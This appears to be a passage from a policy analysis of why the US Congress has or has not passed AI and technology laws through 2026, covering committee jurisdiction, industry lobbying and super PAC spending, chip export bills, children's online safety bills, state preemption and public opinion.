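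A more recent ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, may matter more to Democrats in 2027. On 29 June 2026, the Court ended the 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the Court has been moving power towards institutions it finds easier to understand and hold responsible, and that this makes the government less able to handle complex problems. Congress could no longer be sure that a commission like Bennet's would be independent of the White House. Democrats would be handing AI rules to officials whom Trump could dismiss, so they have a reason to put more of the detail in the statute, which would leave more of the work to committee staff.

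### Committee turf and the proposed AI committee

When a House bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can send it to several committees, and each may demand changes or take no action. The Senate usually sends a bill to one committee, but the chairs of other committees can object when the majority leader tries to bring it up quickly. The leader needs their cooperation because a single senator can use up days of floor time.

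The AI bills of 2026 also assign oversight of AI to different departments. The FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give it to Energy, and Lieu's kill-switch bill would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. These departments answer largely to different committees, so the choice of department would also help decide which committee chairs control AI policy for years.

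Negotiations can also stall inside a single committee. In September Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz said the committee was "working hard" on a possible markup but questioned whether the parties could agree. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

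Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell then released her own framework, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). She is in line to lead the committee from January, so her position will matter more than it did in September.

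Several Democrats want a new committee to coordinate the work. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona urged Senate leaders to create one that would study issues from jobs to critical infrastructure (Office of Senator Gallego). Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November, when Democrats were debating how to act quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee.

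Such a committee would speed up a bill only if it could do more than hold hearings. Hickenlooper wrote that his would "complement" the existing committees, so their chairs might keep all their present power to delay. Congress has occasionally given special committees more power. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills directly to both chambers. In 2002, a House select committee combined proposals from a dozen standing committees into a bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security, and the House passed it within weeks. But that committee was coordinating people who already broadly agreed on the goal. President George W. Bush and House leaders wanted the bill, and the September 11 attacks had made it urgent.

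Van Hollen lost his challenge to Schumer on 1 December, with 12 votes (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). MPR News reported that some senators had withheld public support for Schumer before the vote while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership posts. Senators who bargain for committee seats are unlikely to give up those committees' powers easily. Schumer could still back a select committee, but his spokesperson told Newsweek that he had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs, which suggests he will work mainly through them.

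### Lobbying to block a law and lobbying for one

Technology companies sometimes lobby against any new regulation and sometimes for a federal law that overrides state laws. Getting such a federal law has become more important to them as states have passed AI laws, because they can no longer avoid regulation just by blocking bills in Congress.

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and about $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Meta reported spending more than $13 million in the same six months, though that total covers every issue it lobbies on.

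Much larger sums went into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded one of them, Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. That November, its advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state rules. A rival network, Public First, favors tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections.

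The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June. The money's effect on the result is unclear, since both sides spent heavily and the winner, Micah Lasher, was a former aide to the retiring incumbent. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

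Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The super PACs may also have preferred to help likely winners, who would be in office when Congress voted on AI. Their ads reveal little about voters' views on AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

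Technology companies have had more success blocking bills in Congress than passing them. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta fought it, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never brought it to a vote. Lobbying may not have been the only reason, since he may not have had the 60 votes he needed. Still, the bill's opponents only had to prevent a floor vote to stop it.

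Only Congress can override state AI laws, and the industry failed twice in 2025 to get it to do so, first in the 99-1 Senate vote and then over the defense bill. The industry's demand that federal law limit how strict state rules can be also makes a broader AI bill harder to pass, so its lobbying for a federal law could prevent one from passing.

The election money may influence even members who never face an attack ad, though that effect is harder to see. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network. Members of the new Congress know that it spent heavily against the author of a state AI bill, who then lost, and some may avoid provoking it.

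## What Congress has passed and how it differs from what stalled

Since 2020 Congress has passed three technology laws that optimists cite as evidence it can act on AI. One organizes federal AI research, one forced the sale of TikTok, and one covers intimate images published without consent. None is a comprehensive AI law, but they help show which technology bills pass, especially when compared with the children's online safety bills, which passed one chamber easily and then stalled in the other.

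### Three laws that passed

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required federal agencies to coordinate their AI research and created a White House office to oversee the work. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The act was part of the annual defense bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 over unrelated disputes about social media companies' legal protections and the names of military bases. Congress overrode the veto, 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

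That was the only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term, and it is a weak precedent for passing an AI law against his wishes. He did not object to the AI provisions, which cost companies nothing, and he had less than a month left in office when the Senate voted.

The TikTok law of 2024 was much harsher but targeted one company. It barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The House passed a first version 352 to 65 in March, but the Senate did not take it up. House leaders then gave ByteDance more time to sell, which won over Cantwell, and attached the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate approved the package 79 to 18 in April, and President Joe Biden signed it the next day.

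The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale. When Trump took office that month, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He then extended the pause several times, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a new joint venture in January 2026, a year late, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

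Democrats could likewise win Trump's signature on an AI law, and his administration could then decline to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce it too.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the closest of the three to AI regulation. The law made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, which passed the Senate without a recorded vote and the House 409 to 2. President Trump signed it in May 2025.

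### The chip bills of 2026

Congress passed no law setting duties for AI developers in the first eleven months of 2026. The AI measures closest to passing in early December were three bills to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese firms that rent such chips remotely in overseas data centers, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips by location or through inventory checks. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

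Supporters chose to attach the bills to the annual defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article republished by the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and the Overwatch Act's leading Senate advocate. Senators then added the three bills to their version of the defense bill. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In August, three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, demanded in a letter to Speaker Johnson that the House keep the measures, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

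Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip bills needed. He first backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Congressional leaders had not yet released the final defense bill, so they could still drop the chip measures.

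That happened to a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from that year's defense bill, Faisal wrote. The bill still passed the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day. It included another measure aimed at China, the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in some Chinese technology companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

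Sponsors who rely on a must-pass bill therefore give a few negotiators a veto over what goes in. Such a bill can also become contentious. The House passed its version of the current defense bill only 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If the chip bills become law, Congress will have imposed a costly restriction on one of the world's most valuable companies a year after that company defeated a similar one. But the restriction would apply to exports to a rival country, so American AI developers would not have to test or report anything, and some would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

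### The children's safety bills that stalled

The Kids Online Safety Act won more Senate votes than the TikTok law. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill. The act would have given large platforms a duty of care to design their products with reasonable protections for minors against harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. A House committee approved a weaker version in September. Johnson said he supported the bill's aims but worried about free speech, and he never brought it to the floor. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

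In 2026 the House passed a children's package, but this time the Senate did not. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, combined 12 measures, including rules for AI chatbots. Only Republicans voted for it in committee in March, because Democrats thought it would override too many state laws in return for weak federal protection. In June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on changes. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026), a person close to the talks said the new text would set a minimum standard that state laws could exceed. The deal also added privacy protections for teenagers and a national registry of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data.

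The House passed the package later that month, but key senators had already come out against it. They said it did too little to hold big technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

The chambers had also used different tests for when a platform must treat a user as a child. Under the privacy bill that the Senate approved in 2026, a company would need parental consent to disclose a user's data if the circumstances made it reasonably clear that the user was a child. The House bill would have held small companies responsible only if they knew the user was a child, and large ones only if they knew or deliberately ignored the signs. A platform that never looked for the signs would therefore have a better defense under the House bill.

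By September the House deal was also under strain. A subcommittee advanced a Republican bill requiring parental consent before platforms process data on users under 16, and Pallone said it "directly contradicts" the KIDS Act, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The Senate had still not taken up the KIDS Act. State attorneys general had meanwhile reached a settlement in which Meta agreed to time limits for young users and age verification, protections that Congress had spent years debating.

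### Which differences mattered

| Measure | Who bears the duties | State laws | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | Federal agencies | Unaffected | Defense bill | Law |
| TikTok law | ByteDance, app stores, hosting companies | Not a major issue | Foreign aid package | Law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who post images, platforms | States may go further | Separate bill | Law |
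| Kids Online Safety Act | Large platforms | States may go further | Separate bill | Passed Senate, no House vote |
| KIDS Act | Platforms, including some AI chatbots | Some overridden | Separate bill | Passed House, no Senate vote by September |

Preemption can't explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed and the Kids Online Safety Act failed, because both left states free to be stricter. It did affect the KIDS Act, which won Democratic support only after Republicans narrowed its effect on state laws. That concession is mildly encouraging for people who want a federal AI law that states can exceed. But House Republicans had state laws to protect, because Republican-led states such as Utah and Texas have strict children's online safety laws. Fewer of them have that reason to leave room for state AI laws, since the three states with laws on frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois,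 are led by Democrats.

Being attached to a must-pass bill helped two of the three laws, but it was not essential. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was in a large spending bill that collapsed in December 2024, and it passed on its own a few months later.

Cost to industry explains the difference better, although the total matters less than which companies bear it. The TikTok law passed even though it threatened ByteDance with the loss of its American business. ByteDance is a Chinese company, and its American competitors stood to gain. Several large platforms supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires them to remove material that few of them wanted to defend. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to change how they design their products. Meta and the trade group NetChoice opposed it, although Microsoft, Snap and X supported it.

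Opponents raised free-speech objections to the TikTok law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. TikTok took its case to the Supreme Court, and civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process to censor lawful posts. These objections hurt the Kids Online Safety Act most because its duty of care was open-ended. A platform that receives a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act knows which image to remove and when, but one unsure which posts might contribute to an eating disorder could remove too much. Some liberals feared officials would use the duty against material for gay and transgender teenagers, while some conservatives feared it would suppress their own views.

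The scope of the duties is therefore probably the most important difference, partly because it influences the others. A narrow duty gives fewer companies a reason to oppose it and raises fewer fears about how officials will use it. But five bills are too few to be sure, and support from the House leadership, which all three laws had and the Kids Online Safety Act lacked, fits the results nearly as well.

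This makes the duty of care in the Senate's September AI draft look riskier than the FRONTIER Act's specific requirements to publish reports and undergo audits. AI developers would dispute what "reasonable steps" means, as platforms did. But testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack raises fewer free-speech problems than deciding what teenagers may see, so an AI bill might avoid the objection Johnson raised in 2024.

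### Car emissions, food labels and AI

Congress has passed broader rules for earlier technologies, often when companies asked for them. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined when Congress had overridden state laws on new technologies. It found that federal regulation was most likely when people who wanted rules could make a deal with an industry that feared a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. The best time seemed to be after conflicting state laws had begun to spread but before they were deeply entrenched.

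Car emissions rules followed this pattern. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, over the industry's opposition. Carmakers then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. They changed their minds when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits too, since they could handle two sets of rules but not many more. Congress authorized federal emissions standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep its own.

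Food companies made a similar request in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own nutrition labels. State officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, as they do now with AI. Congress responded with strict labeling rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work similarly.

The industry sometimes gets much more favorable terms. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in a law that took effect in July 2016. Within a month, President Barack Obama had signed a far weaker federal standard that barred states from having their own. No other state had such a law in force at the time, but about half were considering one. The food industry strongly opposed Vermont's law, and Congress overrode it under the modern filibuster.

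Fu and Phillips-Robins thought AI only partly fitted this history. They argued that the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large AI models, which is a national business with serious national security risks, and that states were better placed to handle many uses of AI, such as those in housing and insurance. In September 2025 they called conflict between state rules for developers "plausible, but unrealized". Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, and only Colorado's put extensive duties on developers.

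Since then, the AI industry has become more like the carmakers and food companies that once wanted federal laws. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the industry is spending heavily to get a federal law. But the three state laws are similar, and Colorado has weakened its own AI law. A company that can comply with all of them at once has less reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for getting rid of them.

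The Carnegie study's historical examples are also mostly cases where Congress acted, so they show more about what successful deals looked like than about how often industries got one. Conditions were similar for privacy, where about 20 states have passed general laws and many companies want a national standard, but Congress still has not passed one. Congress also passed the emissions and food label laws before senators used the filibuster as routinely as they do now. The study therefore supports the view that a deal on AI developers is possible, but gives little reason to think it likely in any particular year.

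### What members and voters want

Interest from both parties grew after the AI employees' warnings in September 2026. Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their bill, introduced a year earlier, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would not have to pass the tests to release a system, so the bill would not create a licensing regime. It would also require the Energy Department to propose permanent rules to Congress, which would postpone much of the hardest argument.

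A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Two other House members, Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, founded a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus also planned to work on a federal framework.

Skeptics reply that despite this shared interest in regulation, lawmakers disagree about what it should contain. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill focuses on testing before release, the Lieu-Moran bill on shutting systems down, and the FRONTIER Act on reports and audits. One law could include all three approaches, but opposing positions on state laws, or on whether the government may block a model's release, are much harder to combine. The Senate talks in September ran into that kind of dispute.

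Solender noted that the two parties now tend to cooperate on big legislation after crises. After the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law for semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The first two mainly spent money, which members could spread among many states and industries. The gun law is a better comparison for an AI law because it imposed restrictions. Its provisions were modest, and it passed the Senate soon after a school massacre. This suggests an AI disaster could produce a law quickly, but probably a limited one.

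In NBC News exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many cared about the safety of AI models. Data centers are unpopular for local reasons such as electricity prices and water use. In the same polls, 76 percent opposed a new one in their community, and voters favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Congress could respond to that opposition with a law on electricity costs that doesn't regulate AI models.

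National surveys also show concern, but they don't show what people want done. Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 35, the concerned share rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. But the share among all adults was already 52 percent in 2023, when the Senate held its closed forums and no law followed. The exit poll is more useful to advocates because it suggests that AI now affects how people vote, which members of Congress have more reason to notice.

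None of this produced a House vote before the election. Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he scheduled no AI bill before the recess. His decision is weak evidence of how many members would have voted yes. Without a vote, members did not have to choose a side, and they risked very little by praising a bill that would not reach the floor.
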